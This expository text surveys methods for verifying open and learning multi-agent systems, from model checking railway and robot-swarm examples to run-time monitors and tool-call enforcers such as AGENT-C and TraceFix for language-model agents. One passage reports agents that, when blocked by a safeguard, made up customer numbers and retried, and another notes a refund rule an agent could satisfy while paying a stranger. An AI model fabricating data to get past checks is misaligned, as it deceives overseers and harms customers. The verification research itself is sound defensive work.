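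For collective systems, joining and leaving can be modeled as ordinary actions by giving each agent two extra states, "not yet joined" and "gone". An open run in which seven agents join at various times then corresponds to a closed run with seven agents that all start as "not yet joined". The open system satisfies a formula exactly when the altered closed system satisfies it for every fixed number of agents. An existing algorithm for swarms can decide whether the closed system does so.

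Kouvaros and Lomuscio's robots all ran without a controller. Kouvaros and colleagues also consider systems in which an action can involve one agent and its environment, such as a train and the controller, and only one action happens at a time. The general question is undecidable for these, but a partial procedure can sometimes answer it:

1. Add the two extra states, and try the existing methods for proving or refuting a formula for every fixed number of agents. If one succeeds, report its answer.
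2. Otherwise, look for a cutoff for the original system, without the extra states.
3. Check that newcomers cannot disturb the others. A newcomer must be able to do nothing except take part in the next action that involves everyone, and this action must put it in the same state as the agents that were already there.
4. If there is a cutoff and newcomers pass the check, test every size from zero up to the cutoff. Otherwise, give no answer.

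The check in step 3 suits agents that wait for the next phase of a protocol, like a bidder who arrives during one auction and joins from the next one. Any answer the procedure gives is correct.

Kouvaros and colleagues built both methods into a tool called MCMAS-OP and tried each on one example, using a computer with 16 GB of memory:

| | Robots on a track | Trains at a tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Method | algorithm for collective systems | partial procedure |
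| Reachable states | 1.49 million | 45 |
| Time to build the model | 30 seconds | 0.0023 seconds |
| Memory | 199 MB | 31 MB |
| Properties satisfied | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The robots' sensors may again be wrong by one position. The robots should stop at position 2 or 3 and never reach position 4. The tool confirmed that a robot that reaches the goal region stays there while it is in the system, that a robot that has halted is in the goal region, and that every robot always knows that no other robot will ever reach position 4. For the tunnel, it confirmed that two trains are never inside together and that the signal is red whenever a train is inside. The third property, that a red signal always turns green again, is false.

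### The light that stays red

A short run violates the third property. Two trains join. The eastbound train approaches while the other waits, then enters the tunnel, and the signal turns red. The eastbound train then leaves the system. The signal turns green only when a train drives out of the tunnel, and no train is left inside, so it stays red. New trains can keep joining, but none ever enters the tunnel, and G (red → F green) is false.

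Kouvaros and colleagues attribute the failure to trains that leave the system while they are inside. But their published definition of a train also lets it wait in the tunnel forever, so the closed railway can violate the formula too. To rule this out, the designer needs a fairness assumption that every train in the tunnel eventually drives out. For the eastbound train this is

G (eastIn → F eastDrivesOut).

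With this assumption, the closed railway satisfies the formula. The signal is red only while a train is inside, that train eventually drives out, and the signal then turns green.

In the closed railway, assuming that no train stays in the tunnel forever is equivalent to assuming that every train in the tunnel eventually drives out, because there is no other way to leave. In the open railway, the first assumption is weaker and no longer enough. A train that vanishes inside the tunnel satisfies it, but the signal stays red. Assuming that every train eventually drives out restores the guarantee, but only by ruling out that any train vanishes inside.

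Kouvaros and colleagues let agents leave at any moment partly because devices can lose their connection. But a real train whose radio fails in the tunnel is still there, and the signal should stay red. Suppose the designer adds a rule that turns the signal green as soon as the platform loses contact with the train inside. In the model, this repairs the failure and the trains still never meet, because a train that has left the system no longer counts. On the real railway, the next train may run into the one still in the tunnel. Counting the axles that enter and leave the tunnel would be safer, because the signal would not depend on the trains' radios.

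### What the proofs assume about newcomers

In Kouvaros and colleagues' model, every newcomer runs the same known program, called a template. They note that their results would also hold with finitely many templates. The proofs therefore allow the number of agents to change, but they don't cover agents that run unknown programs. If a new company's trains can pass a red light, a proof that assumes no train can do so does not apply to them. The designer could add this behaviour to the template, but the tunnel rule would then be false.

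They also assume that only finitely many agents join in any one run, although there is no limit on how many. They argue that a physical system can have only as many agents as somebody has built. The assumption does not weaken a claim that something never happens, such as two trains meeting. If two trains ever met, they would do so after finitely many steps, and by then only finitely many trains could have joined.

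A claim that something eventually happens can depend on the assumption that agents at some point stop joining. Suppose every train passes through the tunnel once and then leaves the railway, and the controller always lets the latest arrival go first. If new trains stop arriving and no train gets stuck, even the train that has waited longest will get its turn. If they keep arriving, it may wait forever. A proof that every train gets through would be correct under the assumption, but misleading for a busy railway.

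In *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio let infinitely many agents join during a run but limit how many can be present at once and how much data they hold. A newcomer can then reuse the name of an agent that has left. If the system's rules do not depend on particular names, a pool of names a few times as large as the limit is enough to represent every possible step, and the infinite system has an equivalent finite one. They left a practical method for constructing it to later work. They too assume finitely many types of agent, on the grounds that engineers know the types in advance but not how many agents of each will run.

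*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a method that does not need cutoffs. It starts from the unwanted states and works backwards to the states that could lead to them, without fixing the number of agents. In the paper's example, robots attack a position by either of two routes. A cannon can block one route with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other, and each shot hits at least one of the robots there. A single attacker cannot get past a cannon that uses this plan, but if two advance together, one of them might. The method can also handle agents that join and leave, but it requires templates and can only be used to check whether an unwanted state can occur, not whether something good eventually happens.

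### Outsiders whose programs nobody knows

*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2021) divides agents into controllable ones, which follow the designer's strategy, and uncontrollable ones, which may choose any available action. The number of each kind can change at every step. All agents have the same actions available, and the result depends only on how many agents choose each action, as in a vote.

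They extend ATL so that ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩X φ means that C controllable agents can ensure that φ holds in the next state, against up to N uncontrollable agents. C and N can be variables. Suppose the agents vote on whether to close the tunnel for repairs, which requires more votes for closing than against. The formula

∀N ∃C ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩X closed

means that for any number of outsiders, some number of controllable agents can get the tunnel closed. This is true, because N + 1 agents can outvote N. But the formula

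∃C ∀N ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩X closed

is false, because no fixed number of agents can outvote an unlimited number of outsiders. The difference is important on a platform where one person can register a thousand programs. A designer who cannot limit registrations or keep adding controllable agents needs a guarantee of the second form.

De Masellis and Goranko give an algorithm that checks such formulas by translating them into statements about adding and comparing whole numbers. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of possible actions is limited and the number of either controllable or uncontrollable agents is also limited. If both kinds of agents are unlimited in number, the worst case is far harder.

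This approach partly covers openness in kind, because it requires no knowledge of the outsiders' programs or goals. But the designer still has to know every action the outsiders can take and what each one does. For example, a guarantee about the vote does not cover an outsider who breaks into the software that counts the ballots. An electronic institution can help by limiting what outsiders can do.

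### Newcomers in a simulation

A simulation can include arrivals and departures, but the designer has to decide what kinds of agents arrive, how often they arrive, and where they can leave. If the simulated trains leave the railway only at stations, the light at the tunnel never gets stuck. If trains can also lose contact inside the tunnel, but only in one crossing in a million, a simulated year with six trains an hour has about a 5 per cent chance of including the fault. MCMAS-OP detects the fault however rare it is, because it covers every possible departure.

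Unexpected kinds of newcomers cause as much trouble for a simulation as for a proof. Suppose six trains an hour use the tunnel, each taking four minutes to cross, and a freight company then replaces half of these trains with ones that take 12 minutes. There are still six trains an hour, but according to queueing theory the average wait rises from 80 seconds to 20 minutes. Simulations that covered only crossings of three to five minutes would not have shown the designer this increase.

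The designer can add slower trains to the simulation, but the estimated wait then depends on what share of the simulated trains are slow. Past records may be a poor guide to that share, because the railway's rules influence which trains join. If every train pays the same fee regardless of how long it occupies the tunnel, slow trains get the most tunnel time for their money and may be more common among the newcomers than in the records.

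## What happens to the guarantees when agents learn or run on language models?

A railway can also change when its trains' programs change, even if no train is added or removed. Suppose a designer proves on Monday that the eastbound train never passes a red light, and that night the train's software adjusts itself to save fuel. The proof is still correct for Monday's program, but it doesn't cover the new one, which might pass a red light. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to show that the change was harmless, check the new program, or add a safeguard that works whatever the train learns.

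### Changes that need no new check

Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked out which changes to an agent's plan can never break a property the plan already had. A plan consists of a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. Each move has a condition that specifies which actions, by this agent and the others, lead to it. An agent learns by changing one move at a time. Gordon considers two kinds of property: that some combination of actions never occurs, and that whenever one action occurs, another eventually follows.

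Removing a move, or narrowing its condition, preserves both kinds of property. Such a change can only make some runs impossible, and if all the old runs had the property, so do the ones that remain. This holds even for "eventually" properties. If a plan loses a move that lies between a train's arrival and its green light, the change eliminates every run that used the move, and the remaining runs still contain the green light.

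Gordon assumes that learning always leaves the agent a next step. Suppose instead that learning removed the only move out of a tunnel from a train's plan. The model includes only runs that never end, so it would exclude every run in which the train enters the tunnel. The property "every train that enters eventually leaves" would then hold in the model, even though the real train would enter and stay there.

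Adding a move or widening a condition can create new runs, so it always requires a new check. Redirecting a move is an intermediate case. Suppose a train that used to enter on green now keeps waiting. All its actions and states were possible before the change, so events that were ruled out still can't happen, but the train may now wait forever.

| Change to the plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually follows" properties |
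|---|---|---|
| Remove a move or narrow its condition | preserved | preserved |
| Redirect a move to the agent's present state, or to one it could already reach in one step | preserved if there is only one plan | need a new check |
| Add a move or widen a condition | need a new check | need a new check |

### How one agent's learning breaks another's proof

The middle row requires a single plan because agents with separate plans can rely on one another. Under the law for the tunnel without lights, the eastbound train may enter only at even-numbered steps, the westbound train may enter only at odd-numbered steps, and each must pass through in one step. A designer can prove that the eastbound train never meets the westbound train, assuming the westbound train follows this law. Suppose the westbound train then learns that driving slowly saves fuel, and starts taking two steps to pass through.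 It enters at step 3 and is still inside at step 4, when the eastbound train enters. The eastbound train's program has not changed and the proof about it contains no mistake, but the proof's assumption is now false.

Gordon gives an example of a learned change that looks harmless but breaks a guarantee. On another planet, a rover collects samples from a second rover and delivers them to a lander, which must never transmit to Earth during a delivery. Under its original plan, the lander stops transmitting and gets ready to receive as soon as the rover collects the samples. If the lander learns to remain in its transmitting state instead, its plan, considered alone, still satisfies every "never" property it satisfied before. But the rover can now be ready to deliver while the lander is still in its transmitting state, which was impossible before. At the next step, the rover delivers while the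 lander transmits.

When agents have separate plans, only the changes in the first row are safe without a new check. If the designer records which assumptions about other agents each proof uses, they can see that when the westbound train learns, the eastbound train's proof needs a new check too.

### How much time a partial check saves

Rechecking a plan after an agent learns does not have to start from scratch. Gordon tested several faster methods on three agents with 45 states each, whose joint plan has 91,125 states. When learning widened a condition in the joint plan, a full check of a "never" property took 0.2 seconds on a workstation of the time. A partial check took two millionths of a second because it only had to test whether the newly permitted action was forbidden.

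For "eventually follows" properties, the full check took 48 minutes and the fast method took six millionths of a second, which is nearly half a billion times faster. The fast method checks only the changed move. It rejects a new action that would itself require a response, or that might replace a required response without being one. The method never accepts a harmful change, but it rejected a harmless one in half of the 30 trials. Gordon considers this tolerable because an agent can try many other changes in the time one full check takes.

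The half-billion figure somewhat overstates the saving, though, because the full check did not stop at the first violation and found more than 12,000 of them on average. The saving was much smaller in trials with separate plans, where no change happened to break the property. Rebuilding and checking the joint plan took 0.09 seconds instead of 0.77. Gordon's methods also do not cover time limits or probabilities.

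### Agents that are neural networks

These methods need a plan made up of separate moves. But a neural network computes its output from many weights, and training usually adjusts most of them at once, so there is no short list of changes to examine. Verification tools instead calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs.

Suppose a network sets a train's speed y from one sensor reading x between 0 and 2, and y must never exceed 1.5. The network has two neurons,

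h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x),

and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that y is at most 2. To do better, we can treat x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 separately. One of the neurons is zero in each case, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. The difficulty is that every further neuron can double the number of cases.

In 2017, a group at Stanford verified properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the properties only concerned small changes to particular images. Agents are harder to verify than classifiers because their outputs affect their next inputs. The tool has to repeat the calculation for every step, and its overestimates can accumulate.

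Retraining the network invalidates the proof unless the property holds with some margin. In the example, the speed always stays at least 0.5 below the limit, so the property still holds after any update that provably changes the output by less than 0.5.

### Shields

A designer can also leave the learner unverified and filter its actions, as with the scheduling program that proposes colours for the lights. A filter that looks ahead is called a shield. The designer first works out the states from which the train can stay safe whatever happens next. The shield allows the learner's action if it leads only to such states, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one.

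Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 0.5) = 400 metres to stop. If the learner chooses an action once a second, the train covers another 20 metres before the next choice. The shield must brake whenever the learner proposes to keep going and the train is less than 420 metres from a red light, because by the next choice it would be too close to stop in time.

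The learner can now change every night without a new proof of the red-light rule. But the guarantee still depends on the model of the brakes and on the assumptions about other agents built into the shield. If wet leaves halve the braking force, the train needs 800 metres to stop. If the shield is designed for a westbound train that leaves the tunnel after one step, it fails when that train learns to drive slowly. Removing all assumptions about the other train may make the shield useless, because without a sensor in the tunnel, it can only guarantee that there is no collision by never letting its own train enter.

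### Monitors that check each run

A run-time monitor reads the events of a run, compares them with a rule, and reports a violation or blocks the action that would cause one. It needs no model of the agent. Its verdict covers only the run so far, but it applies to the current program, even if that program has just changed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* considers run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. One monitor, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and each rule took only milliseconds to check.

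Some monitors try to predict violations. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how likely each state is to follow another, and warns when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80 per cent of the tasks. Like proofs, these predictions can stop being valid if the agents' behaviour changes, because they are based on past runs. AgentGuard avoids this by updating its model of the agent during operation.

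### Why simulation results expire too

A designer has to restart the count of failure-free runs after repairing a simulated controller, and also whenever a train changes its own program. If a train changes its program after every 100 trips, no version completes more than 100, so the upper bound on any one version's failure rate never falls below about 3 per cent. Runs of older versions count only if the designer has reason to think the changes did not matter.

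The simplest remedy is to stop the learning, test one version thoroughly, and use exactly that version. A designer who wants the train to keep learning can simulate the learning too. Each run then starts with the original program and includes everything the train learns over, say, a year. These runs estimate the risk of the learning method, so the estimate still applies after the next update.

It does depend on the conditions in which the train learns. If the westbound train also learns, or people change the timetable in response, the eastbound train may learn something it never learned in the simulation. The designer can simulate both trains learning together, but only if the designer knows how the other company's train learns.

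### What can be proved about a language-model agent

A language-model agent consists of a model, which turns text into more text, and ordinary software, which sends the model text and carries out any requests in its answer. These requests, known as tool calls, might look up an order or turn a light green. People can read and verify the software, but the model consists of billions of weights that no one can read as rules. The model may also answer the same question differently each time, and the company that runs it may replace it.

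To see whether a claim is about the model or the software, we can imagine replacing the model with a generator of random text. The claim that the lights are never both green would still be true, because the filter changes "both green" to "both red", so it is a claim about the software. Unless the software also enforces it, the claim that the dispatcher lets the train that has waited longest go first would become false, so it is a claim about the model. The usual evidence for a claim about the model is a series of tests, which go out of date when the model is updated.

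*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and reports on proofs of the first kind. Before an agent starts, a tool called AgentProof checks the graph of steps that the agent's software permits. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a rule about human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. However, an agent that plans as it goes has no such graph, and no system in the survey can prove that such an agent's whole plan is safe.

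Writing the specification is another weak point. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, 96.1 per cent of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the same meaning as the description. Current models probably do much better, but a translation can still look right and pass every later check while expressing the wrong rule.

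The survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very uncertain, mostly because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. It is also incomplete, since a repeat of its search found ten suitable papers that it had missed.

### Enforcing rules while the model writes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present AGENT-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. One of their examples is an online shop, whose agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. AGENT-C works as follows:

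1. The developer writes the rule in a small formal language. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have found the customer's account, and the order must belong to that account.
2. AGENT-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results.
3. When the model writes a new call, AGENT-C adds it to the record. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then checks the result against the rules.
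4. If the call breaks a rule, AGENT-C discards it and has the model write another. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, AGENT-C can go back to the point where the call began and make the rejected text less likely. Otherwise, it has to prompt the model again from the start.
5. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message and no call goes through.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C with simulated customers of a shop and an airline, some of whom tried to cheat. They compared it with AgentSpec, with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, and with agents that had no safeguard. For models with public weights, the average rates of compliance were:

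| Safeguard | Compliance with the rules |
|---|---|
| none | 37.8% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% |
| AGENT-C | 100% |

In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera. The agent with DynaGuard told her the details of the order without finding out who she was.

AGENT-C also increased the share of tasks that agents completed correctly and within the rules, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. For the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent in the shop.

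*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes another study that used the same set of tests. Its safeguard blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked them, they made up customer numbers and tried again. The survey attributes AGENT-C's better result to the way it makes the model replace a blocked call with a permitted one. This explanation is plausible, but the other study used two small models, so the comparison does not confirm it.

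### What AGENT-C's 100 per cent means

AGENT-C's perfect compliance would hold up in the random-text test, at least for rules that forbid a call until something else has happened, but its completion rates would not. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal rule in Kamath and colleagues' paper accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless something else checks who owns the card, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still comply fully.

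Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. A tunnel dispatcher, for example, might have to turn a light back to red after every green. If the model ends the session before doing so, AGENT-C detects the missing call and stops with an error, but the light stays green.

The third condition matters most for multiagent systems. Kamath and colleagues' formal description contains one agent, and only that agent's tool calls change the data. Suppose two dispatchers each control one of the tunnel's lights, and each has its own copy of AGENT-C with the rule "turn your light green only if the other is red". If both lights are red and both dispatchers check at the same moment, both lights turn green. The designer has to prevent this with a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time, or with an agreed exchange of messages.

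### Checking how agents wait for one another

Locks and messages can cause a deadlock, in which no agent can continue because each is waiting for another. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such faults before the agents start. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and the permitted messages. It then writes a protocol, a step-by-step program for how each agent should coordinate with the rest. A model checker called TLC explores every order in which the agents can act. If it finds a fault, the language model receives the sequence of actions that led to it and revises the protocol.

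The protocol leaves each agent's decision open. If a reviewer can either accept a paper or ask for changes, TLC follows both branches, so Xia and colleagues can verify the coordination without knowing anything about the model that will act as the reviewer. TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that no deadlock is possible, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end.

In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. The model checker TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst stopped work after answering each researcher once, so a researcher who requested new data after the reviewer asked for changes waited forever, as did the reviewer and the editor. In the repaired protocol, the analyst continues until every researcher has finished.

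Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks. The first protocol passed for 30 of them, but for only 4 of the 16 hard tasks. The rest needed at most four repairs each. The TLC model checker explored up to 7.7 million states and took at most a minute to check each final protocol.

They then ran all the tasks with agents based on GPT-5 mini, some with deliberate faults such as failing tools. Each agent's prompt contained its part of the protocol, and a monitor rejected any message or lock that was not on the agent's list. Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, using 432 runs for each:

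| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| protocol in the prompt, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| protocol in the prompt, without monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a central program handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| agents coordinate in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The central program got stuck least, but it could not adapt when a tool failed. The first two arrangements in the table both used the protocol, so the difference between them shows the effect of the monitor, not of verification. To measure the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues kept the monitor and ran 15 tasks with protocols that had passed TLC and with ones that had failed. Runs got stuck 14.1 per cent of the time with the protocols that had passed and 31.1 per cent with those that had failed.

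### How verified protocols still get stuck

TLC had ruled out deadlocks in the protocols, yet 8.8 per cent of the monitored runs got stuck. The proof covers agents that follow the protocol step by step, but the monitor checks only whether an agent may ever use a given lock or send a given message, not whether it may do so at that point. If random text replaced the model's output, the software that manages the locks would still prevent two agents from holding the same lock at the same time, but the agents could easily take locks in the wrong order and block one another.

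The proofs also have limits. By default, TLC allowed at most three waiting messages per channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with limits of five and seven for the five tasks with the most channels. Four passed, but the fifth was too large to finish within five minutes even at the original limit. For some hard tasks, they had to lower the limit or simplify how agents retry a failed step. The actual runs kept all the retries, so for those tasks the proof covers a simpler protocol than the one the agents carried out.

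Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could track each agent's current step and reject anything out of order. This would stop agents from taking locks in the wrong order, but it could not make an agent take its next step. If a language-model agent takes a lock and then does nothing more, the others may wait for it forever. TLC would not report this as a deadlock, because it reports one only when no agent can act, and the agent holding the lock still can.

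## What is gained by using proof and simulation on the same system?

TLC found deadlocks in Xia and colleagues' protocols before any agent had run. The runs then revealed agents that got stuck in ways the verified protocols did not allow. Each method exposed faults the other missed. This is the main argument for using both, though it is weaker when both methods leave out the same thing.

### A train that vanishes once in 10,000 crossings

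Suppose that a train loses contact inside the tunnel once in 10,000 crossings on average, and that the signal then stays red, as in Kouvaros and colleagues' open railway. With six trains an hour, this would stop traffic about five times a year. A simulation of 1,000 crossings has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the fault. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the designer has to simulate about 30,000 crossings, whereas a model checker finds it at once, however rare it is.

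| Method | Chance of missing the fault if trains can vanish in the model | Chance of missing it if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| simulation of 1,000 crossings | 90% | 100% |
| simulation of 30,000 crossings | 5% | 100% |
| model checking | 0% | 100% |

If the designer assumed that trains leave the railway only at stations, neither more runs nor a faster model checker would help.

A simulation can measure how much the fault matters, which the model checker does not do. It takes much less computation once the designer knows what to look for, because every run can start with the train already gone instead of waiting for one to vanish. If a technician needs three hours to reset the signal, the trains that queue up are delayed by about 45 hours in total. If this happens once in 10,000 crossings, it adds about 16 seconds to an average wait of 80 seconds. The rate of one in 10,000 still has to come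 from records of real trains.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) applies model checking, simulation and physical experiments to one small task. A humanoid robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up an object, such as a table leg, holds it out and checks three sensors. It should let go only if the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. At least 95 per cent of handovers should succeed for use in a factory, but 60 per cent is enough for research.

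The formal model contained the robot, the person, the sensors and a clock. Webster and colleagues had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each reading was right 95 per cent of the time. The probabilistic model checker PRISM, which calculates how likely a formula is to hold, gave a success rate of more than 99.99 per cent. In the simulator, which ran the robot's real control code in a model of the physical world, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the other 20, the robot dropped the object, which could not happen in the formal model.

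They then tested the real robot. It dropped the object in only 3 of 100 trials without people, so the problem was smaller than the simulator had predicted. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect a gentle pull seven times and lost track of the hand three times.

To correct the simulator, Webster and colleagues gave the object and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, made the simulated person sometimes pull more gently and added tracking errors. The success rate rose to 87.8 per cent in 500 runs. The formal model took several attempts:

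| Change to the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| original guesses | over 99.99% |
| use the sensor error rates from the experiment | over 99.99% |
| let each sensor decide only once per handover | 90.0% |
| let the robot drop the object | 88.2% |
| let the control program crash | 88.0% |

The second row barely differs from the first because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered. But the model applied the measured rates to single readings, when they were for whole handovers. Nobody had noticed this mistake until the two methods disagreed.

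The last row came from the simulator. In one of the 500 runs, the control program crashed while waiting for the software that plans the arm's movements. If the real program crashes equally often, a set of 100 tests with volunteers would have about an 82 per cent chance of missing the problem.

The real gains from combining proof and simulation were finding the crash and correcting the mistakes. The final agreement between 88.0, 87.8 and 88 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The formal model's result is now just the product of four rates, 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998, and the first three come from the experiment it is supposed to confirm. Webster and colleagues also tuned the simulated pull by trial and error until the failures matched. They acknowledge that the experiment alone would have given a similar success rate. The experiment was also enough to rule out factory use, since a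 robot that succeeded 95 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of failing 12 or more times in 100.

### Robots that lose one another

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied a rule that keeps a swarm together by radio. Each robot drives straight ahead and regularly checks how many others are in range. If too few are, it turns round. Once it finds the swarm again, it turns in a random direction. The specification, written G F connected, required every robot to be in contact infinitely often.

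The model had two or three robots on a small grid whose opposite edges join up. In the first version, the robots could move in any order as long as none waited forever, because no common clock controls real robots. The model checker found a run in which two robots permanently lose contact. But that run depended on one robot taking several steps while the other stood still, and real robots move at nearly the same speed. Two other versions, in which the robots took turns, had a similar problem because a robot that lost contact had to wait before it could react.

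Dixon and colleagues therefore made all the robots move at once. Dismissing a counterexample as unrealistic is risky, because the flaw it shows may be real, but they had a good reason to do so. The real robots check their contacts several times during each movement, so two robots that lose each other react almost simultaneously.

With this change, two robots always found each other again, but three did not always do so. In one counterexample, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while the third starts in the next column and drives south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows them at the same speed, always two squares behind and one square out of range. The other two stay in contact with each other, so they never turn back.

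Dixon and colleagues built a simulation without a fixed grid size to check that the small grid had not caused the counterexamples. They gave it their starting positions and settings, and each time they could produce a run of the same form. The flaw was already known from earlier work on the rule, which makes it a good test of the method. Simulation was also the only practical way to study larger swarms. Even three robots on an 8 by 8 grid have about 134 million combinations of states, and earlier simulations of the rule typically used 40 robots.

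### Robots that get in one another's way

In *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012) built the formal model before the robots' program. They wanted a swarm to gather on one of two black spots on the floor within 1,000 seconds. In their method, the designer writes down the required properties and improves a model until it satisfies them. The designer then moves on to a simulation and then real robots, and returns to the model whenever a later stage contradicts it. Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014) contrast this with the usual practice of writing a program and fixing it until the swarm behaves as intended, a practice that depends entirely on the developer's skill.

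The model counted how many robots were on each spot and ignored their exact positions. If robots left a spot with a fixed probability, 20 of them had at best a 15 per cent chance of gathering in time. Brambilla and colleagues then made robots more likely to stay where they sensed others nearby, and the chance rose to 79 per cent. They had improved the design without simulating a single robot. The simulation, however, did not match the predictions:

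| Number of robots | Model's prediction | Successful simulated runs | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 100 of 100 | not changed |
| 20 | 79% | 53 of 100 | 53% |
| 50 | 25% | 2 of 100 | 1% |

In the model, robots could enter a spot without meeting any obstacle, but in the simulation they spent time avoiding collisions, and robots that had stopped on a spot blocked others. Brambilla and colleagues corrected the model by lowering the probability that a robot enters a spot, from 0.0625 to 0.0475 for 20 robots and to 0.041 for 50.

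The correction fits the results but doesn't explain them. It uses a value chosen separately for each swarm size, so the corrected model cannot predict what 30 robots will do. A better model would calculate the probability from the number of robots in the way. Even the uncorrected model was useful, though, because for all three sizes the setting of the robots' rule that was best in the model was also best in the simulation.

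Ten real robots then gathered in time in all ten trials. This is encouraging, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The trials also did not show whether the corrections for 20 and 50 robots were right, because interference mattered least with ten robots.

### From a counterexample to a test and back

A counterexample is a list of abstract states, so the designer has to add details before a simulator can run it. For the signal that stays red, this takes four steps:

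1. Copy the starting state and the order of events. The signal is green, the eastbound train enters the tunnel, and then it loses contact.
2. Add what the formal model leaves out, such as the train's speed and where in the tunnel it loses contact.
3. Turn the formula into a check that can fail in a finite run. G (red → F green) might become "the signal never stays red for more than ten minutes".
4. Run many variations, with other speeds, places and arrival times.

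If the simulated signal also stays red, the designer probably has a real fault to repair, and can keep the scenario as a test for every later version. If the signal changes, the designer looks for the first event at which the two runs differ. The formal model may allow something impossible, like Dixon and colleagues' robot that stands still while the other drives away, or the simulator may leave out something that really happens, such as trains losing contact.

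The designer can also generate tests from a formula that has not failed. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) does this for self-driving cars. The program takes a rule written in a version of LTL for finite runs, constructs all the distinct starting scenes the rule describes and various ways each could continue, and then simulates them. Random scenarios might never include the situation the rule is about.

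An unexpected simulation run can also lead the designer to correct the formal model. Suppose a detailed simulation includes the length of the trains, and the westbound train hits wagons that are still in the tunnel after the eastbound locomotive has reported leaving. The formal model has no such run because it treats trains as points. The designer adds a state in which the locomotive is out and the wagons are still inside, and the model checker now finds the collision too. After moving the sensor to the end of the train, the designer has to check all the formulas again, since a new state can break properties that used to hold.

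Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, describe this exchange for several mobile robots on a shared floor. They wrote a formal model in a version of Rebeca with clocks and a matching simulation in ROS2, a common framework for robot software. The formal model had no graphics, but in the simulation they saw robots taking poor routes or turning aside too early. They changed the simulation code, made the same changes in the model and adjusted the model's level of detail until the two behaved alike in selected scenarios. Repeated simulations then confirmed the model checker's predictions, including rare safety problems that ordinary simulation does not always reveal.

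### What to prove, simulate and monitor

These cases suggest that proof suits rules that must never be broken, if the part of the system that enforces them fits into a small model. At the tunnel, the rule is that trains never meet, and the code that sets the lights enforces it. Simulation is better for collective behaviour and performance, such as the average wait or the time that 50 robots take to gather. *AERoS* (2023), a guide to assuring the safety of robot swarms, divides requirements in a similar way. It recommends simulated or physical tests for a swarm with a faulty motor, because the physics of a bad wheel is hard to model formally. It recommends formal analysis for the time that robots spend in each state of their program.

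Some important rules cannot be expressed in a small model. The robot BERT 2 had to start each task at a restricted speed, but it broke this rule in 20 of 98 tests with volunteers and in 63 of 500 simulations. PRISM could not check the rule because the formal model contained no speeds. In such cases, the designer can add a simple part that enforces the rule and is small enough to verify. Webster and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's speed when it resets.

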